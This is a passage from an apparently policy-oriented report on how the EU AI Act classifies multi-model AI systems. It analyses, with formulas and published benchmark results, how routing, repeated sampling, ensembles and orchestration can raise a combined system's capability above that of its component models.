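A product that people can use for almost anything is harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The draft would treat three versions of the two-model assistant roughly as follows.

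| How the third party sells the assistant | High-risk? | Duties for the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For ranking job applicants | Yes | All the high-risk duties |
| For any purpose, with a disclaimer, but with instructions that suggest employers could use it to rank applicants | Yes | All the high-risk duties |
| For analysing laboratory data, with high-risk uses excluded consistently in every document | Probably not | Mainly transparency |

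The components and the assistant's score on a capability test are the same in each row. None of the eight areas is defined by how capable a system is. The third party can leave the high-risk category by rewriting its documents and restricting what it sells the assistant for. That is reasonable if the worry is an unfair hiring decision, since a product that nobody uses for hiring cannot make one. Such restrictions do much less to address a dangerous ability in chemistry, which someone could misuse even if the contract forbids it.

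The high-risk duties also do not apply yet, because the EU's amendments of June 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a third party that sells the assistant for ranking applicants has few duties under the Act beyond those that apply to everyone.

The same amendments deal with customers who change a system's purpose. If an employer buys the laboratory version and adapts it to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The third party must then cooperate by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the assistant fails, and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use.

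The third party in turn depends on A's and B's developers for information. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent's provider should obtain the technical documentation that the Act requires from model providers and account for the models' known limitations in its own risk management. But providers of free and open-source models are exempt from supplying this documentation unless the models pose systemic risk. If A and B qualify for the exemption, the third party will have only what their developers chose to publish, and must find out for itself how the two models fail when used together.

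### Risks that appear only in combination

Some EU rules do cover a risk that arises only when several compliant components work together. If the assistant is high-risk, its provider has to manage the risks of the whole system, including those that neither A nor B has alone. The draft guidelines' rule on linked systems, described earlier, would stop the provider from avoiding this duty by splitting up the product. Under the code of practice, providers of models that pose systemic risk are also expected to consider how a model behaves with tools and other software around it, but this does not help when every model is below the threshold.

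The gap concerns systems that are capable but not high-risk. Suppose the assistant exceeds the invented capability threshold that A and B each fall below, and the third party sells it only for work with laboratory data. A's and B's developers do not have to assess systemic risk because each model is below the compute threshold and the Commission has designated neither. The third party does not have to assess it either, because its duties for the system depend on how it is used. They can all comply with the AI Act without anyone testing whether the combination could help a user make a dangerous chemical. If it caused serious harm, none of them would have to report the incident under the Act, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems and models with systemic risk.

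The two legal papers on agents differ more in emphasis than in substance on this question. Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle. They advise providers to begin with an inventory of everything an agent does, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. They say an agent's legal duties depend on where it operates, what actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. This is a good guide to complying with the law, but it does not include capability among the factors that determine those duties.

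Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. They think it assumes that a risk belongs to a particular model or system, and that one company can identify the risk from what its suppliers disclose. When many companies contribute to an agent, perhaps none of them sees the whole agent. Companies that supply only the tools an agent uses may be neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so they have few duties. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information the Act already makes companies collect.

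Their analysis focuses on agents that use a model with systemic risk and are also high-risk systems, where the Act imposes the most duties. The laboratory version of the two-model assistant meets neither condition, so their criticism applies to it more strongly. The Commission's FAQ on agents does not close the gap. It confirms that the rules for models and systems can both apply to one agent, and Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

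Enforcement is split as well. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities generally supervise high-risk systems. The June amendments make the AI Office responsible for a system when the same company developed both the system and the model it is based on. That works well for a company selling an agent built on its own model. It is less clear who would supervise the two-model assistant, because its coordinator comes from the third party but its two strongest models do not.

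Other laws can apply to whoever assembles a system. In the EU, these include data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. A Chinese criminal case that Sun and colleagues describe shows how a court can separate an assembler's responsibility from a model developer's. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the underlying model could already write such material. The court looked instead at what they had added, including their changes to the standing instructions and their setup of the safety limits, and held them responsible for what the finished product did.

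## When can a combination do what none of its parts can?

Under the AI Act, a capable assistant can go untested if every model in it is below the threshold. How much this matters depends on how much capability combining models can add. A system can gain by sending each request to the model best at it, by trying a task many times, by using models that fail on different tasks, or by dividing a task among specialists. A simple formula describes each gain and the conditions under which it disappears.

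### Sending each request to the better model

On the invented test for the two-model assistant, A scores 80 on programming and 40 on chemistry, and B the reverse. Let r be the router's accuracy, meaning the share of requests it sends to the model that is stronger on that kind of request. The assistant then scores

80r + 40(1 − r) = 40 + 40r

If the router picks a model at random, r = 0.5 and the assistant scores 60, the same as either model alone. The assistant's score passes the threshold of 70 once r exceeds 0.75, and reaches 80 with a perfect router.

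This gain requires models with different strengths and a router that can identify which strength a request needs. If A and B each scored 60 on both halves, the assistant would score 60 however good its router was. Chemistry questions are easy to distinguish from programming tasks, so the assistant could plausibly score close to 80 on this test. Routing would be much harder if A and B were good at different chemistry questions and the wording didn't show which model suited each question.

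Every answer produced by routing is one that A or B could have given alone. B already scores 80 on chemistry, so it would have crossed a chemistry-only threshold of 70 before anyone built the assistant. The assistant crosses the invented threshold because that threshold averages two abilities, and neither model is strong in both.

### Trying many times

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

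1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. Researchers call this figure coverage, or pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out the standard definition for a whole benchmark, which applies the formula to each problem and averages the results.

The order matters because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts because it solves a fifth of the tasks half the time and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would then solve almost all of that fifth, for a coverage of about 20% instead of the 65% calculated from the average success rate. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, which is exact only if every task is equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small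 model from 2024, solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The model's success rates on the individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Coverage also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, whereas a user normally receives one answer. The system therefore needs a selector that recognises a right answer. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a selector that makes mistakes. Let t be the share of right answers it accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, and fails when there are none, it succeeds with probability

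(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The second factor is the chance that the selector accepts anything at all. It rises towards 1 as the attempts continue. The first factor, a / s, is the chance that an accepted answer is right, and more attempts do nothing to improve it. For a model with p = 0.1 and a selector that accepts every right answer, the formula gives these results:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Success with 10 attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
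| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% |
| 10% | 46% | 53% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A selector that accepts everything is choosing at random, so the system does no better than a single attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the system can keep trying. If the selector rejects every wrong answer but also half the right ones, 20 attempts still give a 64% chance of success.

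The same model could therefore gain a lot from repeated attempts at one dangerous task and almost nothing at another. A programmer can run code against tests, and an attacker can test an exploit on a copy of the target software, but someone with ten proposed chemical syntheses may have no quick way to find the one that works.

A system that can't check answers can choose the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer on 40%, with its other errors scattered. A vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always return that wrong answer, which makes voting worse than a single attempt. If the wrong answer came up on only 20% of attempts, the vote would almost always be right. Bay and Yearick show that voting can solve at most the share of a benchmark's problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

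Models can also judge the answers, but adding judges can make the selector worse. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote over many judgements lowers the limit a / s if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. For example, suppose each judgement accepts any right answer 90% of the time, accepts a third of the wrong answers 80% of the time, and never accepts the rest. A majority vote over many such judgements then raises the acceptance rate from 90% to 100% for right answers and from 27% to 33% for wrong ones. With p = 0.1, the limit falls from 27% to 25%. The real judges met the condition for lowering the limit on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

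Measured scores also show these limits on selection. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed near 38%.

### Using models that fail on different tasks

If two models each solve 30% of tasks and their errors are independent, at least one of them solves

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

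of the tasks. If they solve exactly the same tasks, the figure stays at 0.3, and if they have no solved tasks in common, it rises to 0.6. In general, it is the sum of the two success rates minus the share of tasks that both models solve. Again, the system needs a selector to benefit. If it picks one of the two answers at random, it is right 30% of the time in all three cases.

A second attempt by the same model can also raise the chance of success to 0.51, if that model has a 30% chance on every task. An evaluator should therefore compare a pair of models with two attempts by one model. The pair has an advantage when the first model keeps failing on the same tasks. Suppose model A succeeds 60% of the time on each task in one half of a set and never in the other half, and model B has the opposite pattern. Ten attempts by A solve almost every task in its good half and none in the other, or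 about 50% of the set. Five attempts by each model solve about 99%, because 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99 for each half.

Iyengar proves more generally that, with a fixed number of attempts, giving some of them to a second model raises coverage only if the second model is better on the tasks the first still fails. Real models often fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, two small models from different companies, had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. The failures of newer or more specialised models may overlap less, so an evaluator would have to measure the correlation for the models being evaluated.

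Shared errors also weaken a vote among different models. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their votes count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had a correlation of about 0.39, so their votes count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent votes.

The two-model assistant could use this method instead of routing. Suppose the coordinator sends every task to both A and B, and a perfect selector picks the right answer whenever either model gives one. If their errors are independent, the assistant scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88 on each half, or 88 overall. If A solves every programming task that B solves, and B solves every chemistry question that A solves, the score is 80, the same as with perfect routing.

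### Dividing a task among specialists

Some tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If a task has five steps and a model independently gets each one right with probability 0.7, it completes the task 0.7^5 = 17% of the time. Five specialists that each handle one step, with a success rate of 0.9, complete it 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. A modest advantage on each step makes the system about three and a half times as likely to finish.

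The two-model assistant shows the same effect in a task with one programming step and one chemistry step. If we treat the test scores as success rates, A completes the task with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and so does B. If the coordinator gives each step to the stronger model, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Perfect routing raises the assistant's average score by a third, from 60 to 80, but doubles its success rate on the two-step task, so a test made up of separate questions would understate the gain.

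Dividing a task among specialists helps only if its steps are separable and the specialists can pass their work on reliably. If each of the four handovers in the five-step example goes right 95% of the time, the specialists' success rate falls from 59% to 48%. If each goes right only about 73% of the time, it falls to 17%, the same as the single model's. The advantage is also smaller if success on one step makes success on the others more likely. In the extreme case, where a system gets either every step right or none, the single model succeeds 70% of the time and the specialists 90%.

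Dividing a task also lets a system check each step before moving on, which can help even with only one model. If the 0.7 model can try each step twice and a reliable selector checks the results, it succeeds at each step with probability 1 − 0.3^2 = 0.91 and completes all five steps 62% of the time. If the selector can only check the finished work, at least one of two full attempts succeeds 31% of the time. Checking every step would let this model slightly outperform the five unchecked specialists.

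Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a result about the extreme case in which each part completely lacks something the other has. In the smallest example, reaching a forbidden goal requires two abilities and each of two agents has only one, so they can reach the goal together but not alone. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that logicians already knew of the phenomenon. The proof shows that testing each agent separately for the forbidden goal cannot guarantee that the pair is safe, but it does not show how often real models complement each other in this way.

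Spera also examined 900 records from public benchmarks of AI systems using several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step with more than one prerequisite. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but because the tasks were ordinary, it doesn't suggest that models below the threshold often combine into dangerous systems.

### What combining copies of one model can add

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, by Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, examines when a designer can combine the outputs of differently prompted copies of a model to get something that no prompt to a single copy could produce.

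They use a principal-agent model, a tool from economics for situations in which one party can only steer another through rewards. The system designer is the principal and the copies are the agents. A list of non-negative numbers describes each output, with one number for each characteristic, such as the share of papers in a reading list that are about economics. The theory has two kinds of limits:

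- **Limits on the model.** Some combinations of characteristics are beyond it. For example, it may be unable to produce good references without also inventing some. Linear inequalities describe what is feasible.
- **Limits on prompting.** The designer can reward only broad features, each of which mixes several characteristics. Each copy returns the feasible output that earns the most reward within its computing budget.

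A designer can elicit an output if some reward and budget would make a single copy produce it. Aggregation adds something when the designer can elicit each separate output from one copy but not the combined output. This can happen in three ways.

**Feasibility expansion** means that the combined output is one no single copy could produce. Suppose characteristic 3 is desirable, characteristics 1 and 2 are two kinds of error, and the model always produces at least as much error as good material, so x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂. One copy produces (1, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1). Taking the smaller number in each position keeps only what the two outputs share and gives (0, 0, 1), which has no errors because the copies made different ones.

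**Support expansion** means that the combined output has characteristics that don't appear together in any of the separate outputs. Suppose a designer wants equal amounts of characteristics 1 and 2, written (½, ½, 0), and can reward two features. Each unit of characteristic 1 adds 1 to the first feature, each unit of characteristic 2 adds 1 to the second, and each unit of characteristic 3 adds 0.6 to both. The desired output scores ½ on each feature, but (0, 0, 1) scores 0.6 on each with the same total, so a single copy of the model will never return the desired output. The designer can instead ask one copy for characteristic 1 and another for characteristic 2, then average their outputs.

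**Binding set contraction** is less intuitive. A limit is binding when an output lies exactly on it. Suppose the model cannot produce more error than good material, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃, and good material adds only 0.2 to each feature. The model could produce the pure output (0, 0, 1), but adding as much error as the limit allows brings a higher reward. Two copies again produce (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which both lie on the limit, while their common part, (0, 0, 1), lies inside it. Aggregation here recovers an output that the model could always produce but that the available rewards could not elicit.

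The theorem is that aggregation can help only if the combined output is infeasible for one copy or differs from every separate output through support expansion or binding set contraction. Otherwise, a single copy could have produced the same result, however crude or precise the prompts. Feasibility expansion always adds something for some set of features, but support expansion and binding set contraction may not. For example, combining (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1) adds a missing characteristic to each output but gives the designer nothing new. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also give stricter versions of those two conditions, which together with feasibility expansion determine exactly when aggregation can help.

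For an evaluator, feasibility expansion is the most important mechanism because it gets past a limit of the model itself. The other two get past limits of prompting, so a better prompt to one copy of the model might achieve the same result. For example, in an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, researchers wanted a reading list split between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but allowed only broader topics in the prompts. Combining two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest list from a single prompt contained no macroeconomics. When they allowed the exact topics in the prompt, one copy produced a list with about half of each.

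They also tried to show feasibility expansion, using lists of papers on blockchains. Of the papers that appeared in both of two lists, 22% were about distributed systems, compared with 39% in the closest list from a single prompt. That search covered only prompts in a fixed format, so it does not show that the model couldn't produce the better list. Most of their further experiments, which used newer models and mixtures of different models, also supported the three mechanisms.

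The theorem covers only copies of one model, which all have the same limits, so it does not determine whether the two-model assistant can do more than its parts. B can do chemistry that A cannot, so adding B makes new outputs available even without aggregation. The theory also leaves out chance, because each copy returns an output that maximises its reward. Choosing one of several outputs therefore adds nothing in this framework. Real models give varying answers, so repeated attempts with a good selector can help a great deal. The theory also does not cover tool use, fine-tuning or copies that respond to each other over several turns.

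### Local checks and collective results

Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander use a counterexample to argue that checking each component is not enough (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*). In their example, AI components approve or reject loan applications. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so the components are less certain about its members. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's estimated score, then approves the applicant if the result is above a fixed level.

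The local check is whether a component treats two applicants with the same final score and circumstances alike. The collective rule is that the two groups' approval rates must not differ by more than a set amount, say 5 percentage points. Suppose estimated scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and approval requires 50 after a penalty of 10 points for long credit histories or 20 for short ones. The components then approve 40% of the group with long histories and 30% of the group with short ones. This breaks the collective rule, even though every component passes the local check on every decision.

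This proves that a system can violate a collective constraint even when every component always passes its local check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result "deliberately modest". It concerns fairness, not capability, and does not show that such failures are common. Even a single component with this scoring rule would produce the same gap, because the local check measures consistency instead of approval rates.

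Their simulation adds some interaction by having 200 components become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The difference in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points with no local violations. The researchers chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the size of the gap is not an estimate for real lending.

A bank could find the unfairness in the counterexample by measuring the approval rates of any one component. But an evaluator who gives the two-step task to A and B separately would see each complete it 32% of the time, and would have to test the assistant itself to find that it succeeds 64% of the time.

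## How much do measured scores change with the configuration?

In published experiments, running several models or several copies of one model together has raised average test scores by as much as 28 percentage points and lowered them by as much as 40. More often the change is a few points. Changing the harness around a single model has moved its score by 37 points.

These results come from three kinds of comparison. Some researchers compare a multi-model system with its own best component, which shows whether combining the models improved the score. Others compare the system with a stronger single model, which shows whether it reaches that model's level. A third kind runs the same model in two harnesses, which shows how much of the score depends on the surrounding software.

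The ideal experiment for the two-model assistant would combine models that each fall below a threshold and check whether the combined system exceeds it. Most published multi-model systems instead include some of the strongest models available at the time.

### Land's puzzle solver

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles, each showing a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, withholds some puzzles for official tests. On 3 February 2026 it announced that a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had scored 72.9% on them, the highest result at the time.

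*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at a puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model receives the puzzle as text in 8 attempts, receives it as a picture in 10, and writes a program that transforms the grid in 11. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each reads all of them, including the reasoning, and names a first choice worth two points and a second choice worth one. The two answers with the most points become the system's guesses.

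| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (high effort) | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system built around Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

The assembly scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the best component on this list, and cost about 20 times as much per puzzle. Failed calls to OpenAI's service probably inflated that cost. In Land's own run, the public puzzles cost $19.69 each.

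The gain from mixing models is hard to separate from the gain from making many more attempts than a single model does. GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging, while Gemini 3 made seven attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 made one. A full run cost about $2,400, and Land did not run a version in which GPT-5.2 made all 29 attempts. The other models contributed something, since Claude solved several puzzles that the others did not, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 complemented each other on pictures. But a panel of judges drawn from all three models did worse than a panel of three copies of GPT-5.2.

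The public puzzles have 167 test grids in total, and Land's records show how many the system could have solved with different ways of selecting an answer.

| Method | Grids solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect selection from the attempts | 144 | 86% |
| The three judges | 128 | 77% |
| The two most common answers | 120 | 72% |

The judges could recover a right answer that a vote would have missed. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges used one of their two guesses on the only right answer. However, a simple vote over many varied attempts already solved 72% of the grids. GPT-5.2's 52.9% comes from the official puzzles, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of the gain came from the extra attempts and a smaller part from the judges.

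Land tuned the system on the public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. It scored 72.9% on the official puzzles, which were new to it, so tuning to particular puzzles cannot explain that score.

### Small coordinators in front of large models

The coordinator in the two-model assistant has 8 billion parameters. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a real coordinator of that size, Orchestrator-8B, at NVIDIA. It can call a web search, a code interpreter and several other models, including GPT-5. Training rewarded it for right answers, low cost, speed and following users' preferences about which tools to use.

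They tested it on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. They also tested other models as the coordinator.

| Coordinator | No tools | Search and code tools | Tools and other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 5.2% | 14.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |
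| Orchestrator-8B | not tested | not tested | 37.1% |

Orchestrator-8B started as Qwen3-8B, which scores 3.2% alone, so an evaluator who tested only the coordinator would badly underestimate the system. Most of the improvement did not need special training, because the ordinary Qwen3-8B reached 30.6% once it could call the other models, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.

The gain over the best component is much smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 with search and code tools scored 35.1%, 2 points less than the whole assembly. The assembly led by similar margins on FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning (76.3% to 74.0%), and on τ²-Bench, where models use software functions to handle requests (80.2% to 77.7%). The larger benefit was in cost, which averaged 9 cents per question with Orchestrator-8B and 30 cents with GPT-5 and tools across Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

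Su and colleagues also gave the coordinator a new set of models that did not include GPT-5. The system's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%. Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest model in the new set, scored 19.8% with search and code tools, so the system was again about 2 points ahead. On FRAMES the system led by more, 73.8% to 63.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least, the system's score depended mainly on the best model it could call.

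Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has built even smaller coordinators. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model of 0.6 billion parameters to choose which of seven models acts next. The coordinator also assigns the chosen model to plan the work, do it or check it, and the process ends after at most five turns. Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 of the coordinator's parameters by repeatedly testing slightly different versions and blending the best ones.

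TRINITY scored 86.2% on recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5. The difference is about four of the 175 problems in the test. TRINITY's coordinator could also call four open-weight models, but by the end of training it called only GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on this benchmark.

Another experiment in the same paper separates the benefit of mixing models from the benefit of planning and checking. Xu and colleagues kept the roles but sent every turn to a single model. With GPT-5 in every role, the system averaged 66.0 over four benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for the mixed system. But on RLPR, a reasoning benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role scored 43.0 and the mixed system scored 40.7.

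Sakana AI now sells two products of this kind, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. Both coordinate a pool of models that includes Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, according to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). Fugu, the basic version, picks one model at a time. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps, each specifying a subtask, the model that will do it and the earlier answers that model may see. The method comes from *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), in which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on "expensive language models".

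Fugu-Ultra beat its best listed component on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. Its largest gains on programming tests were between 4 and 5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a system can fix problems in real software projects, it scored 73.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the difference was 0.2 points.

Averages over all the benchmarks show how much of the gain could come simply from knowing which model is best at what.

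| | TRINITY, four benchmarks | Fugu-Ultra, eleven benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best all-round component | 66.0 | 70.5 |
| Best component on each benchmark | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| Assembled system | 70.4 | 74.4 |

The middle row shows the score a user would get by picking the strongest model for each benchmark with hindsight. Picking this way accounts for more than half of each system's advantage over its best all-round component. The systems gain about 1.5 points more by choosing well between models within a benchmark or combining their work on the same problem.

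Switching models during a task can affect the score when the task has many steps. Fugu, which uses only one model at a time, scored 80.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5. Sakana AI found that Fugu alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude at critical points in debugging. The same approach did worse on SWE-Bench Pro, where Fugu scored 59.0%, 10 points below Claude alone.

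Sakana sells Fugu-Ultra and ran these tests itself, and differences of a few points are hard to interpret. Where possible, it took the components' scores from the companies that developed them, which may have used different harnesses. In one experiment, however, Sakana gave every system the same harness and computing budget. Each system made 123 successive attempts to improve a small language model's training program, and Sakana repeated the experiment three times. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781 (lower is better), a gap smaller than the typical variation between runs of the same system.

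### Assemblies against stronger single models

Land's system beat GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger model that it did not contain, by 18.7 points. Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and it led single models for about two months. Within days of the official result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook it with a score of 84.6% on the same benchmark.

Land had expected this. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 sometimes nearly double from one generation of models to the next, and new models were already narrowing the gap at a fraction of the cost. Land predicts that the same design would score higher with stronger models but beat the best of them by a smaller margin. On that view, an assembly shows early what single models will soon be able to do.

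A single model on a leaderboard can also use a lot of inference compute. The earlier preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think cost about twice as much per puzzle as Land's system and scored 28 points lower. The number of models in a system is a poor guide to how much compute it uses, which matters if an evaluator is worried about what people can do with a large budget.

Sakana also claims that Fugu-Ultra performs about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which are not among its components and were not publicly accessible when Fugu-Ultra launched. The evidence is charts that compare Sakana's scores with Anthropic's published ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both versions of Fugu score above the two Anthropic models. But Fugu scored 95.5% and its components scored between 92.0% and 94.3%, so this benchmark does little to distinguish strong systems.

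Sakana AI's product announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, refers to export controls on Anthropic's models and offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If a company can match a restricted model by connecting unrestricted ones, restricting the single model achieves less. Sakana's benchmarks give some evidence that this is possible for programming and science questions. They do not show that Fugu matches the restricted models in whatever capabilities led a government to restrict them, and Fugu's component models are themselves close to the frontier.

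NVIDIA's coordinator, Orchestrator-8B, scored 80.2% on τ²-Bench, lower than the 84.2% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5. Su and colleagues got only 77.7% from GPT-5 in their own tests and attribute the difference from OpenAI's score to how they set up the benchmark.

### When more agents do worse

The largest controlled comparison found that teams often perform worse than one agent with the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Each configuration paired one of nine models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of five arrangements:

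- a single agent;
- independent agents whose outputs the system joins together without checking them;
- agents working under a central coordinator;
- agents that discuss the problem until they agree;
- a central coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the total number of steps, so an agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives the single agent's average score and the percentage by which the worst and best teams differed from it.

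| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

These percentage changes are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, the best team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, while in Minecraft the worst team lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, another test of fixing software, every kind of team did between 2% and 15% worse than the single agent. On command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better and centrally coordinated agents did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration for these last two benchmarks.

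The agents' logs help explain the difference. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. The team used much of its budget on messages. Financial research suits a team better because agents can search different sources at the same time instead of one after another.

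Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. Their data include exceptions, such as office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9% but agents that discussed the problem did slightly better.

They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures are estimates of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that ended in failure was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

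This experiment has two important limits when applied to a system like the two-model assistant. A team made of copies of one model can divide the work, but it cannot combine one model's strength in chemistry with another's in programming. The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show the most a team could do, because someone determined to complete a task could give every agent a full budget.

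Research on mixing different models has produced conflicting results too. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model writes a combined answer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that using several different models "consistently yielded better results" on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a system's replies. The combined answers also did better than answers the model that wrote them selected from the original answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) later questioned whether mixing different models helps.

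Xu and colleagues compared TRINITY with other systems, including Mixture-of-Agents, which scored 83% on mathematics but only 39% on LiveCodeBench. TRINITY with GPT-5 in every role scored about 60% on LiveCodeBench. A trained router scored 28% on RLPR, while picking a model at random scored 32%. Researchers may set up rival methods less carefully than their own, but a system that contains GPT-5 and scores about 20 points lower than GPT-5 is clearly making poor use of its best model.

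GPT-5's result as a coordinator is similar. When Su and colleagues let it call other models as well as tools, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% to 21.2%, because it often passed work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. An evaluator who tested only that configuration would conclude that the system was much less capable than GPT-5 itself.

### One model in different harnesses

The widest gap for a single model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark that puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for the model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is not tailored to any company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

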